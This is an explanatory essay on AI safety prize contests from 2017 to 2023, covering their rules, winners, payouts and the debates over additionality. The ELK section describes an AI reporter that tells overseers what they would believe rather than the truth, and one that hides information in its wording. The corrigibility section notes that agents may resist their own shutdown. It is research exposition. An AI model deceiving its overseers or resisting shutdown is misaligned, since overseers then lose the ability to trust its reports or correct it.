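# The AI Alignment Prize and the AI safety prizes that followed it

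## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Developers can rarely train a system directly on what they want, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, and a capable system may score well on the stand-in in ways that nobody wanted. In 2017 few people worked on alignment full time, and most of them were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a centre at UC Berkeley, or small teams inside OpenAI and DeepMind. Much of the remaining discussion took place on blogs and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where both professionals and amateurs wrote.

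Funders mostly use grants for field-building, the AI safety community's term for enlarging or improving a research field. Researchers receive a grant before they do the work, on the strength of a proposal or a record. They receive a prize afterwards, so they, rather than the funder, bear the risk that the work fails, and they need another source of income in the meantime. Sponsors announce an inducement prize in advance, with criteria, to get a particular kind of work done, and give a recognition prize for work that already exists.

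The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize announced it in advance like an inducement prize but judged it much like a recognition prize, and most of the arguments about it start from that combination. A recognition prize raises the standing of the work, so it can succeed even if every winner would have done the same work for nothing. An inducement prize is worth its money only to the extent that it causes work nobody would otherwise have done, a property called additionality.

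### The rules

*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 in November 2017 for publicly posted work that advanced the understanding of alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz was a blogger and Vladimir Slepnev a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, and no organisation backed their contest. The money came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

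An entry had to appear online for the first time between 3 November and 31 December 2017, contain novel ideas and be the entrant's own work. It could be of any length and could be technical, philosophical or strategic, including work on social, economic and political questions. The organisers did not want general AI research, or work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems unless it was relevant to AI smarter than people. Between one and five winners would share the money, with at least $2,500 for first place. The organisers said judging would be subjective, and Christiano had the final say. People who submitted early could get comments and revise their entries before the deadline.

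The organisers' decision in the comment thread to let professionals enter mattered more than most of the written rules. A professional alignment researcher had asked whether to hold back, since the work was already their job and it might be better to encourage others to join. The organisers replied that they did not want to exclude experts. Another reader asked what chance anyone else had of contributing something useful if professionals were entering.

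### Four rounds

The first round went far better than the organisers had expected. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported over 40 entries, tripled the total prize money to $15,000, and named six winners, one more than their rules allowed. For round 2 they promised at least $10,000, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) again raised it to $15,000. Participation then fell, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported only 12 participants in round 3. They guessed that two and a half months had been too short and gave round 4 more than twice as long. Round 4 received 10 entries.

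| Round | Entry period | Purse promised | Entries | Prizes | Paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov to 31 Dec 2017 | $5,000 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about $375 |
| 2 | 15 Jan to 1 Apr 2018 | at least $10,000 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | about $405 |
| 3 | 15 Apr to 30 June 2018 | at least $10,000 | 12 (participants) | 2 | $10,000 | about $833 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 Dec 2018 | at least $10,000 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

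The payments total $60,000. LessWrong's reference page on the contest, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total as $50,000, but this is an addition error, because the page lists the same four sums as the table.

The average payout per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three quarters, but these figures are too weak to show that money does not attract alignment work. When entrants decided whether to enter, they could not see the payouts in the last column. They knew only the promised purse, which the judges exceeded in three of the four rounds. Dividing the promised purse by the number of entries gives about $125, $270, $833 and $1,000, so the average entrant's prospects did improve, perhaps eightfold, even as entries fell. That is some evidence that expected winnings of a few hundred dollars were not what had attracted the early entrants, but very little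 evidence of what a purse of $500,000 would have done.

The unit of counting also shifted. The round 3 figure is for participants, some of whom sent several pieces, and from round 4 the organisers allowed each participant only one entry. Round 4 was also by far the longest. By the month, the decline looks worse than it does in the table: about 20 entries a month in round 1, 15 in round 2, 5 in round 3 and 2 in round 4. (People tend to submit near deadlines, so a longer round should not be expected to bring in proportionally more.)

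This doesn't mean that the best entries got worse. In round 4, the judges paid out twice the minimum, and four in ten entries won a prize, compared with roughly one in seven in the first two rounds.

### What won

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won the $5,000 first prize in round 1 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens. Picking the highest scorers partly selects for measurement errors in their favour. A measure pushed to extreme values may no longer track the goal. If the measure and the goal merely share a cause, raising the measure directly does nothing for the goal. Other agents with different goals may game the measure once they know it is being used. Within a few months, a reader had worked with Garrabrant to turn the post into a formal paper, and then entered it in round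 2.

Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, won $7,500 in round 3 for *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*. It proposes building a mathematical theory of learning agents and proving guarantees about how well such agents serve people. Mowshowitz and Slepnev valued it mainly because it explained Kosoy's choice of problems concretely enough for others to disagree. The agenda was still active seven years later, when Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, was looking for newcomers to train in it.

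Alexander Turner won twice for work on side effects, the damage that an AI may do while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to. In the posts that earned him $2,500 in round 3, he proposed whitelisting, in which the designers list the kinds of change that an agent may make and penalise all others. He also discussed a flaw in the idea, "clinginess": an agent that counts every change in the world against itself will try to stop other people from changing things too. His round 4 winner, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the list with a set of other goals that the designers give the agent besides its task. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of those goals after acting and after doing nothing. The larger the difference, in either direction, the larger the penalty. Smashing a vase or seizing a factory changes what the agent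 could do later, so it is penalised for both, and the designers don't have to specify in advance that vases matter.

The other first prize in round 4 went to Abram Demski and Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays. Textbook theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game, with a fixed set of actions and enough mental capacity to model the whole game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, its parts can fail or work against each other, and it may build successors more capable than itself. The essays explain which parts of the theory fail for such an agent.

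Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won or shared 8 of the 17 prizes, worth $38,000 of the $60,000, with Demski as a co-author on one award. Outsiders also won, especially early on. John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Alex Zhu had no affiliation, but together they received $5,000, all of it in the first two rounds. The judges gave Maxwell $2,000 because they liked the philosophical ideas around his proposal, though they said they "aren't fans" of the proposal overall.

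### The dispute over additionality

The argument began in April 2018 over the round 2 first prize, which went to Tom Everitt of DeepMind and the Australian National University (ANU) and Marcus Hutter, also of ANU, for a detailed paper on how agents that learn from rewards can come to pursue the wrong thing. Commenting on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement of the results, a reader objected that the paper was 67 pages long and must have been under way before the round opened. The reader asked why it should be rewarded if the point was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened.

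The funder answered that his long-term aim was a world in which people who do good alignment work reliably have plenty of money. Turning the paper down would "save" money only in the sense that he would have it and a researcher would not. He also thought that if the prize tested for additionality, every winner would need to look as if the prize had made a difference, which would make it harder for the judges to tell when it really had. There was already more implicit pressure of this kind than he liked.

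Other readers mostly took his side, though for different reasons. One pointed out that a prize meant to raise the prestige of alignment work needs an audience that trusts the judges to pick the most useful work, and that the authors' motives do not matter for that purpose. Another thought that an ideal prize would select for both usefulness and additionality, but that selecting for additionality without strange side effects looked hard. The objector accepted that the boundary was fuzzy but held that this paper was well beyond it. When asked how a rule might draw the line, the objector also did not want a rule, because people would game it, an example of Goodhart's law, the subject of the previous round's winning post.

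The funder's point about distorted evidence seems right, but only for individual entries. Judges probably cannot tell which author needed the prize. A sponsor can still design a contest for additionality, for example by limiting who may enter or by paying for early drafts, without requiring anyone to argue that they needed the prize. The organisers had already given up the option of limiting entry when they invited the experts to take part.

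The evidence that the prize caused work is testimony, and the best of it comes from winners. In the discussion after Mowshowitz and colleagues announced the results, Garrabrant wrote that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had sat in his drafts folder for months, 20 percent written, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He thought the prize had also started him writing in public, and so had led to his later posts. Kosoy said when the contest closed that without the prize she would probably have written the agenda much later or not at all. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but an essay felt suitable for this contest. Both were professionals who already had the ideas, so the prize did not add a researcher to the field. It did get them to write the ideas down, and $5,000 or $7,500 seems a low price for that.

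Turner's case is harder to classify. When he worked on whitelisting, he was a student researching computational molecule design, and he thought about alignment for perhaps five to ten hours a week, on walks and in dull lectures. He had no research funding during the school year and taught to support himself. He was the sort of person the critics wanted the prize to reach, but the prize was hardly the cause of his work on whitelisting, which he had developed for an internship application and extended as a final project in a statistics course.

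People who never won a prize also said the contest had affected them. In early 2018 one reader said that it had spurred them to put real effort into alignment. They were confident that money was not the reason, and guessed that they had been motivated by the signal that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. A round 1 entrant credited the contest with getting them to write up an idea they had had for months. Another reader searched a body of philosophical literature for something to enter and found nothing worth submitting, so the contest also prompted work that a list of entries would not show. Several others said they had thought about entering but had done no extra work. A survey of the applicants, which one commenter proposed at the end, might have shown which of these responses was typical.

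Sceptics of the prize had grown more critical by January 2019. Commenting on *Announcement*, which gave the last results from Mowshowitz and Slepnev, one reader wrote that since the first round the contest had amounted to money for the best alignment work of the previous few months, mostly by people who would have done it anyway. The reader had stopped thinking about the contest. A member of the LessWrong staff wrote that no winner seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment. They had not entered themselves because they had a job and a competitive piece would take about a month. Turner replied that he had won while working on a full-time project outside alignment.

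According to the most developed defence of the prize, the money spent on established researchers in the first months was wasted if taken alone, but it was meant to change what people expected. If a few researchers produce most of the value in a field, a prize has to run long enough for promising people to notice a steady reward, build their skills and enter, which could well take more than a year. Expecting newcomers to beat the best current work within six months means assuming that alignment is fairly easy and that talent for it is common. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the prize very hard to judge, because the organisers stopped at about the time the predicted effect was due to begin.

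### Why it stopped

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the contest when they announced the round 4 results on 20 January 2019. They thought it had stimulated a lot of good work but was not worth continuing in its current form, because participation kept slowing. Slepnev said he had suggested stopping and the others had agreed. He did not enjoy working on a project that was not growing, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making it grow.

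He thought that the prize had too little prestige. People do not usually work for a chance of money unless the sum is "stupidly large", he wrote, and he expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. He thought prestige would work better, but a new prize has none. This one had perhaps gained a little. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the alignment centre at UC Berkeley where Turner had been an intern, announced Turner's win on the day of the results (CHAI, 2019). Everitt had also written that the recognition mattered more to him than the money. The other constraint was time, which a participant in the closing discussion called the main cost, while still thinking the prize a good way to spend money. LessWrong takes this to mean the organisers' time.

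One reader disagreed that the number of entries would keep falling. If *n* people compete for a purse *P*, the average entrant can expect *P*/*n*, so each person who drops out makes entering more attractive to the rest, and *n* should settle somewhere above zero. Slepnev replied that entrants also want prestige, and that winning brings less prestige when few people compete, so a fall in *n* can lead to further falls. Who was right depends on which effect is larger. The promised *P*/*n* rose and entries fell in every round, which fits Slepnev's account better, but there were only four rounds, and the small drop from 12 to 10 could equally be the start of a plateau. The same reader thought that the last two rounds looked like a reasonable steady state for so small a prize, and that the first two had set everyone's expectations too high.

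Slepnev attributed the high early turnout to novelty. Another commenter suggested that around 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research did so early on, then gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. This commenter had felt the same way in round 2. A third person suspected that competing with professionals already paid for the same work put people off. These explanations could all be true, but they call for different remedies. If the cause was novelty, no change to the rules would have helped much. If amateurs were getting discouraged, inviting experts in November 2017 was a mistake, at least for a contest with a single prize pool.

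Most of the proposed redesigns started from the second diagnosis. One would have split the prize into a conventional prestigious award and a prize without rounds, which would pay out whenever a piece of work passed a certain standard, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for it. The proposer thought that such prizes might reach a tipping point if a productive researcher could expect to make a living from them. Another commenter wanted sponsors to commit to future rounds when they announced the first, because nobody would spend six months on an idea without some confidence that the reward would still be there. The commenter admitted that this was expensive "in terms of both money and trust". Smaller proposals included nominations in place of self-submission, a round every two years, and modest payments for good attempts that failed.

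One participant concluded that a prize for the best work was the wrong approach. They argued that beginners need gradual rewards and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring would serve them better than a competition. Others proposed paying the mentors of successful newcomers. One critic objected that senior researchers were already the scarcest resource in the field and that most of those able to mentor already did. The critic added that paying them to mentor more would take time from their own research, and that money could not quickly produce more senior researchers. The critic preferred having each mentor take on a team, borrowing mentors from other fields to teach general research skills, and writing better introductory material.

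Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize and asked people to pester him if he didn't do so within a month. They did, several times, and he set a calendar reminder. The post seems never to have appeared. LessWrong lists six posts about the prize, and the last is the announcement of its closure.

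## Contests on set alignment problems, 2022 and 2023

The AI Alignment Prize accepted almost any work on alignment, so its judges had to compare 67-page papers with blog posts. Later organisers set a particular problem instead. ARC, whose founder Paul Christiano had funded and helped judge the earlier prize, ran a contest in January and February 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). This is the problem of how to train an AI to report truthfully what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

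### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem with a toy example. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors, locks and traps. Its main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show next. People rate these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to highly rated ones. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

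The video can still show a diamond after the real one has been stolen. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the simple example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The raters see a diamond and approve, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves tape up photographs. Yet the predictor must contain the information that something is wrong, because otherwise it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the theft.

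The developers would therefore like to ask it. They could add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

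- The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the world into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the easy cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and the developers have no reliable labels for those cases. If people mislabel some of the easy cases, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

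To improve the data, Christiano and colleagues considered having a skilled operator steal the diamond in ways that fool the raters, and then label the videos correctly. This would catch a reporter that copies the raters, but not one that reasons as well as a person who has thought of every trick the operator might try. That reporter would pass every test people could devise and still miss tampering that relied on physics they don't understand.

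### How the contest worked

ARC's researchers treat such problems as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible, but if that fails, the builder must propose another method. ARC rejects a method after a single plausible failure because it wants methods that still work on AI far more capable than people, when there may be no time to develop a replacement.

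The contest invited outsiders to play the builder. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it went like this:

1. An entrant described a training method precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it.
2. ARC checked the method against its published list of difficulties. For example, the human simulator might be far simpler and quicker to compute than the direct translator, and some tampering might leave no trace that people could ever find.
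3. If ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat the method, the entrant won at least $5,000.
4. ARC could then publish that counterexample, and later entrants had to deal with it too.

ARC offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that it had not already considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. A proposal could win without solving ELK. ARC also offered to read rough outlines and tell people whether they were on track. It gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest.

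This gave entrants a much better idea of what would win than the AI Alignment Prize had. They could test their proposals against the list before submitting them.

### One proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks won $20,000, the most ARC paid for any entry. ARC credits him with the idea of requiring the reporter to be continuous.

Suppose a robber hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. The camera records the screen moving on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The world has hardly changed between attempts nine and ten, so the direct translator gives much the same answer both times, that the diamond is gone. The human simulator answers "gone" nine times and then switches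 to "safe", because a person watching the tenth video would see nothing wrong.

The proposal would penalise such jumps. During training, the developers pick pairs of the predictor's internal states, *z*₁ and *z*₂, that are close together, and add a penalty that grows with the difference between the reporter's answers, *R*(*z*₁) and *R*(*z*₂). This penalises the human simulator for its sudden switch, but should penalise the direct translator very little.

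This works only if nearby internal states describe similar worlds. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as a set of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the sentences, but it can change whether they describe the diamond as being in the vault. The direct translator then has to change its answer sharply between neighbouring states, so it incurs the penalty, and the human simulator can easily score better. ARC also considered making the predictor use a smoother representation, but smooth changes in one quantity can still produce abrupt changes in another. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

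### What ARC received

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No award reached the $50,000 maximum. The total comes to about $1,390 per proposal, and about 28 percent of proposals received money, though both figures are slightly rough because one award could cover several proposals from the same entrant.

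The AI Alignment Prize had attracted about 100 entries over four rounds and paid $60,000. ARC received twice as many entries in about six weeks. This is only weak evidence that more prize money attracts more work, because ARC also offered a well-defined problem, quick feedback and the possibility of a job.

Early proposals won more money on average. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in awards for the 30 proposals that arrived before 14 January, or about $2,330 each. The other 167 received $204,000, or about $1,220 each. The growing list of counterexamples could explain the difference, but ARC also admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

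ARC was surprised by how many good submissions it got, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and they resembled one another more than it had expected. ARC credited 28 individuals and teams with the main families of prizewinning ideas, and 16 of them had proposed versions of the same idea, which was to reward the reporter when its answers are useful to a second AI.

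The simplest objection to that idea is that a reporter can hide useful information in its choice of words while giving false answers. ARC gave $1,000 to versions that this trick defeated and at least $5,000 to versions that blocked it, for example by allowing only a few possible answers. The reporter would then have to hide the information in its choice of which false world to describe, which ARC thought required a substantial extra assumption. So even with a published list, the difference between $1,000 and $5,000 depended on ARC's view of what counted as a new assumption. ARC acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and warned that failing to win was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

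ELK remains unsolved. Christiano and colleagues posed it hoping to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. After the contest, Xu still gave perhaps a one in three chance of solving it in full. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is perfect during training. This fits ARC's advice to entrants that they would probably need to look inside the model, and the proof does not rule out methods that do.

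*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under several labelled levels of oversight and then asks it to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. Some ELK entrants had proposed something similar, and ARC objected that a model may behave badly when given a label for a level of oversight that never occurred in training. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behaviour. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

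### Finding people

The $274,000 contest did not produce a solution, but ARC wrote in the rules that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, wrote more bluntly in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest "exists mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". Because of his board seat, he did not receive the $15,000 that his own proposals would otherwise have won. He reported that ARC was worried that good candidates would rule themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

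A contest meant to find researchers can succeed even if every proposal fails or repeats something ARC had already thought of. Its additionality depends on whether ARC met or encouraged people who would otherwise have done something else.

Jacob Hilton is the clearest success by this standard. He won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another, and by 2026 he was vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He is the only named winner among the five full-time researchers ARC lists. His recent work includes *Low probability estimation* (2025), on estimating the probability of AI failures too rare to show up in random testing. If ARC would not have hired him without the contest, the total prize money was a reasonable price for finding him.

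Marks probably stayed close to the subject too. A Samuel Marks, most likely the same person, co-wrote a 2025 paper on training language models to explain other models' internal activations, which is much like training a reporter.

The contest did not necessarily lead to either career. People who could read ARC's long, dense report and write a prizewinning proposal within weeks already had the skill and interest that lead to a research career. Hilton was already a researcher at OpenAI. The contest may have identified such people without changing what they did. Comparing the later careers of entrants just above and just below the $5,000 bar would be more informative, but ARC did not publish all the submissions.

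The better evidence for additionality comes from a review of the ELK report written about a year later. The reviewer had entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley, and described it as one of the main topics of conversation among AI safety people there in January and February 2022. People held weekend retreats about ELK, and many junior researchers used it as their first test of whether theoretical alignment work suited them. A friend the reviewer invited to Berkeley to work on ELK stayed and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500.

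A LessWrong curator was less impressed by the research. The curator guessed that hundreds of hours of work and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars had gone into it, but was not aware of any proposed solution that ARC had found both new and very promising. The two views are compatible, since one concerns people and the other solutions. The friend who moved to Berkeley isn't among the named winners, so a list of prizes probably misses much of the contest's effect. It is harder to tell how much of that effect came from the money, because the report gave newcomers a concrete problem when the field had few, and some of them might have worked on it without a prize. The reviewer also thought that having so many people work on one problem may have reduced independent thinking.

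### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards, funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set two problems with a deadline of 1 March 2023. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. The other was corrigibility, particularly how to design a capable AI that lets people shut it down. The organisers asked for written proposals of up to 500 words and allowed supplementary material.

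They received 118 submissions and awarded seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totalled $66,000, or about $560 per submission, and went to about 10 percent of submissions. The amount per submission and the share of submissions that received money were both well under half of ARC's.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for work on the shutdown problem. He proved that, under certain conditions, more useful agents will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations. He then proposed avoiding this by training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown happens at different times.

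Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that two attractive rules for such an agent conflict. Under the first rule, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value. Under the second, it prefers any action that does better both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't, so that it never gives up value to influence its own shutdown. An illustrative case with four actions shows the problem:

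| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first rule makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, and the second makes it prefer B to C and D to A. Its preferences are therefore circular, so anyone designing such an agent has to give up at least one of the rules.

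The judges also rewarded understanding, as ARC had. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for work on goal misgeneralisation, although the judge John Wentworth did not find the proposal itself particularly promising. By contrast, Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for a full research paper in which they used language models to generate 154 datasets for testing other models. They surely didn't do that work for a contest with a 500-word limit, so the award raises the same doubt about additionality as the prize for Everitt and Hutter's paper in 2018.

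When the organisers announced the contest, the main criticism was of the judges, Wentworth, Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco and Nate Soares. One commenter thought highly of them but counted, from a quick search, only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among the four. The commenter argued that it would look to outsiders as if the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find one senior machine learning researcher willing to take its ideas seriously. A second commenter expected established researchers to find the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and a panel of insiders "pretty fishy", even if the judging was fair and the entries were good. This commenter was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, another AI contest, and said that more measurable criteria, a larger panel and outside reviewers had reduced the problem somewhat there.

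The organisers replied that they had chosen people who could evaluate the entries, and that few researchers had thought much about either problem. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares of a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers would have liked more precise criteria and a more diverse panel, but did not think anyone had yet defined the problems well enough for precise grading. They had also asked several machine learning researchers for feedback before launching, and none had called the contest extremely weird. In any case, they were not mainly trying to attract established researchers.

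The first commenter was not convinced, and still guessed that more than 60 percent of their own lab would react badly to the panel. The organisers' defence of the judges' expertise seems sound, but their last point doesn't answer the objection, because established researchers can form an opinion of the field from a contest whether or not the organisers want them to enter.

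## Essay contests to change a funder's beliefs about AI, 2022 and 2023

The ELK contest and the AI Alignment Awards paid for ideas that alignment researchers could use. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered far larger prizes for arguments that would change its beliefs about AI. It spent heavily on AI because it thought advanced systems might do enormous damage, but it felt that outsiders had not examined the estimates behind this view enough. If those estimates were badly wrong, the fund would want to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, so an essay could be very valuable to it without contributing anything to alignment research. The fund also wanted a "bold and decisive" test of prizes as a way of giving money away.

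### The FTX prize

*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) listed three probabilities and the prizes for changing them. The probabilities were estimates by Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, and concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI meant roughly AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that changed the world as much as that would.

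| Proposition | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

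The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of these questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position. It promised to award at least $195,000 even if nobody changed Beckstead's mind, with $50,000 each for the three most informative essays and $15,000 each for at least three more.

The fund's staff judged the entries. They acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. As a check, a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting near-term events, would read some of the popular entries. If the panel thought the staff had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant could receive $200,000.

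Suppose, for example, that Beckstead's 20 percent estimate for AGI by 2043 assumes that existing methods will be enough, given sufficient computing power. An essay then persuades him there is a 60 percent chance AGI needs a further discovery that nobody will make by 2043. His old estimate applies only to the other 40 percent, so his new one is 0.4 × 20 = 8 percent, and the essay wins $500,000. To win $1.5 million, the essay would have to raise the 60 percent to more than 85 percent.

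But if Beckstead had already given the obstacle a 30 percent chance, the same essay would miss the threshold. His estimate without the obstacle would be 20/0.7, or about 28.6 percent, and the essay would lower it only to 0.4 × 28.6, or about 11.4 percent. Entrants could not tell which case applied without knowing what he already believed.

### Objections to the design

Several readers complained about this. One had begun an essay arguing that the risk was higher, but Beckstead had probably read the same arguments, and the reader could not tell which other belief explained their disagreement. Beckstead pointed to a report by Joseph Carlsmith that divides the risk into a chain of premises and gives each a probability. He said he would probably change his estimate if someone convinced him that those probabilities should be much higher or lower. The report helped with the question about risk,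 but he estimated dates by blending several intuitive models.

Another reader noted that Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of reports that Beckstead relied on. Some reviews were very critical, and one economist put the chance of explosive economic growth at about zero. The reader thought experts would be more willing to enter if they knew why these reviews had not persuaded the fund. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had published a response to each review, and that some critics objected to false precision rather than to the size of the estimate. His responses would have been useful to entrants, but they did not explain Beckstead's own reasons.

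The thresholds also drew criticism. If two essays each moved Beckstead halfway, the prize might go only to the one he read second. A forecaster proposed paying for every shift in proportion to its size. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, answered that small shifts are worth much less than proportionally. Suppose a funder splits its money between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI, according to how likely it thinks each is. If its belief changes by one percentage point, it moves one percent of its money, and that money does only about one percent more good. A ten-point change moves ten times as much money and improves the use of each dollar ten times as much, so it is worth about a hundred times more. (This assumes logarithmically diminishing returns.)

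The forecaster accepted that large shifts might be worth much more than small ones, but still thought it safer to reward information than changed minds. Under the thresholds, someone with evidence on both sides could do better by publishing only one side. This seems right, and it is a real drawback of the design, although paying for tiny shifts would have required Beckstead to report his beliefs with implausible precision.

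The scope was narrower than the fund's stated aims. The fund said in its announcement that it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, but it offered no threshold prize for showing that. One reader pointed out that an essay showing that alignment would cost ten times what the fund expected could matter as much as one showing a tenfold change in the risk, and would probably be easier to write. Beckstead replied that the fund wanted to start with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

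Others thought three months was too short for anyone who did not already have an argument in mind. The fund also did not promise to read every entry. One reader warned that it would miss good work by unknown authors, because half the winners of Open Philanthropy's recent Cause Exploration Prizes had attracted almost no attention online.

### What happened after FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about seven weeks after the contest opened, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, told entrants that the fund was now very unlikely to pay any prizes.

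Open Philanthropy did not take over the FTX contest, but it tried to give the entries another chance at a prize. On 21 November, Schukraft (2022) announced a new contest in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, with less prize money, different judges and different criteria. Open Philanthropy later confirmed that it would accept anything published since 23 September, the day the FTX contest had opened.

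The essays survived because most entrants had posted them publicly. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page still lists many of them, including Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, by a writer who uses the name porby.

porby is also the best witness to the contest's additionality. They had a grant for part-time work on AI safety, did all of that work as usual, and wrote the essay in time they would otherwise have spent on unrelated business. They said it was extremely unlikely that they would have written it without a prize or some other payment. The FTX prize therefore caused at least one widely read essay, although its author won nothing from the Future Fund and is not among Open Philanthropy's winners. porby also noticed a drawback while considering another prize: entrants have a reason to keep ideas to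 themselves until they submit, so that their entry looks more novel.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

In March 2023, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 for essays on one of two questions:

- What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
- If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability of an existential catastrophe because people lose control of it?

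They described the prizes as much smaller than FTX's. The top prizes were, but the total prize money was more than the $195,000 FTX had guaranteed.

Open Philanthropy dropped the thresholds. Its judges gave two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs about AGI's arrival or dangers, and one third to whether it clarified the underlying concepts. An essay could count as informative if it changed a judge's central estimate, changed how the judge spread probability around it, or showed what to research next. After a blind screening to remove entries not made in good faith, the judges would choose at least 24 finalists and then six winners.

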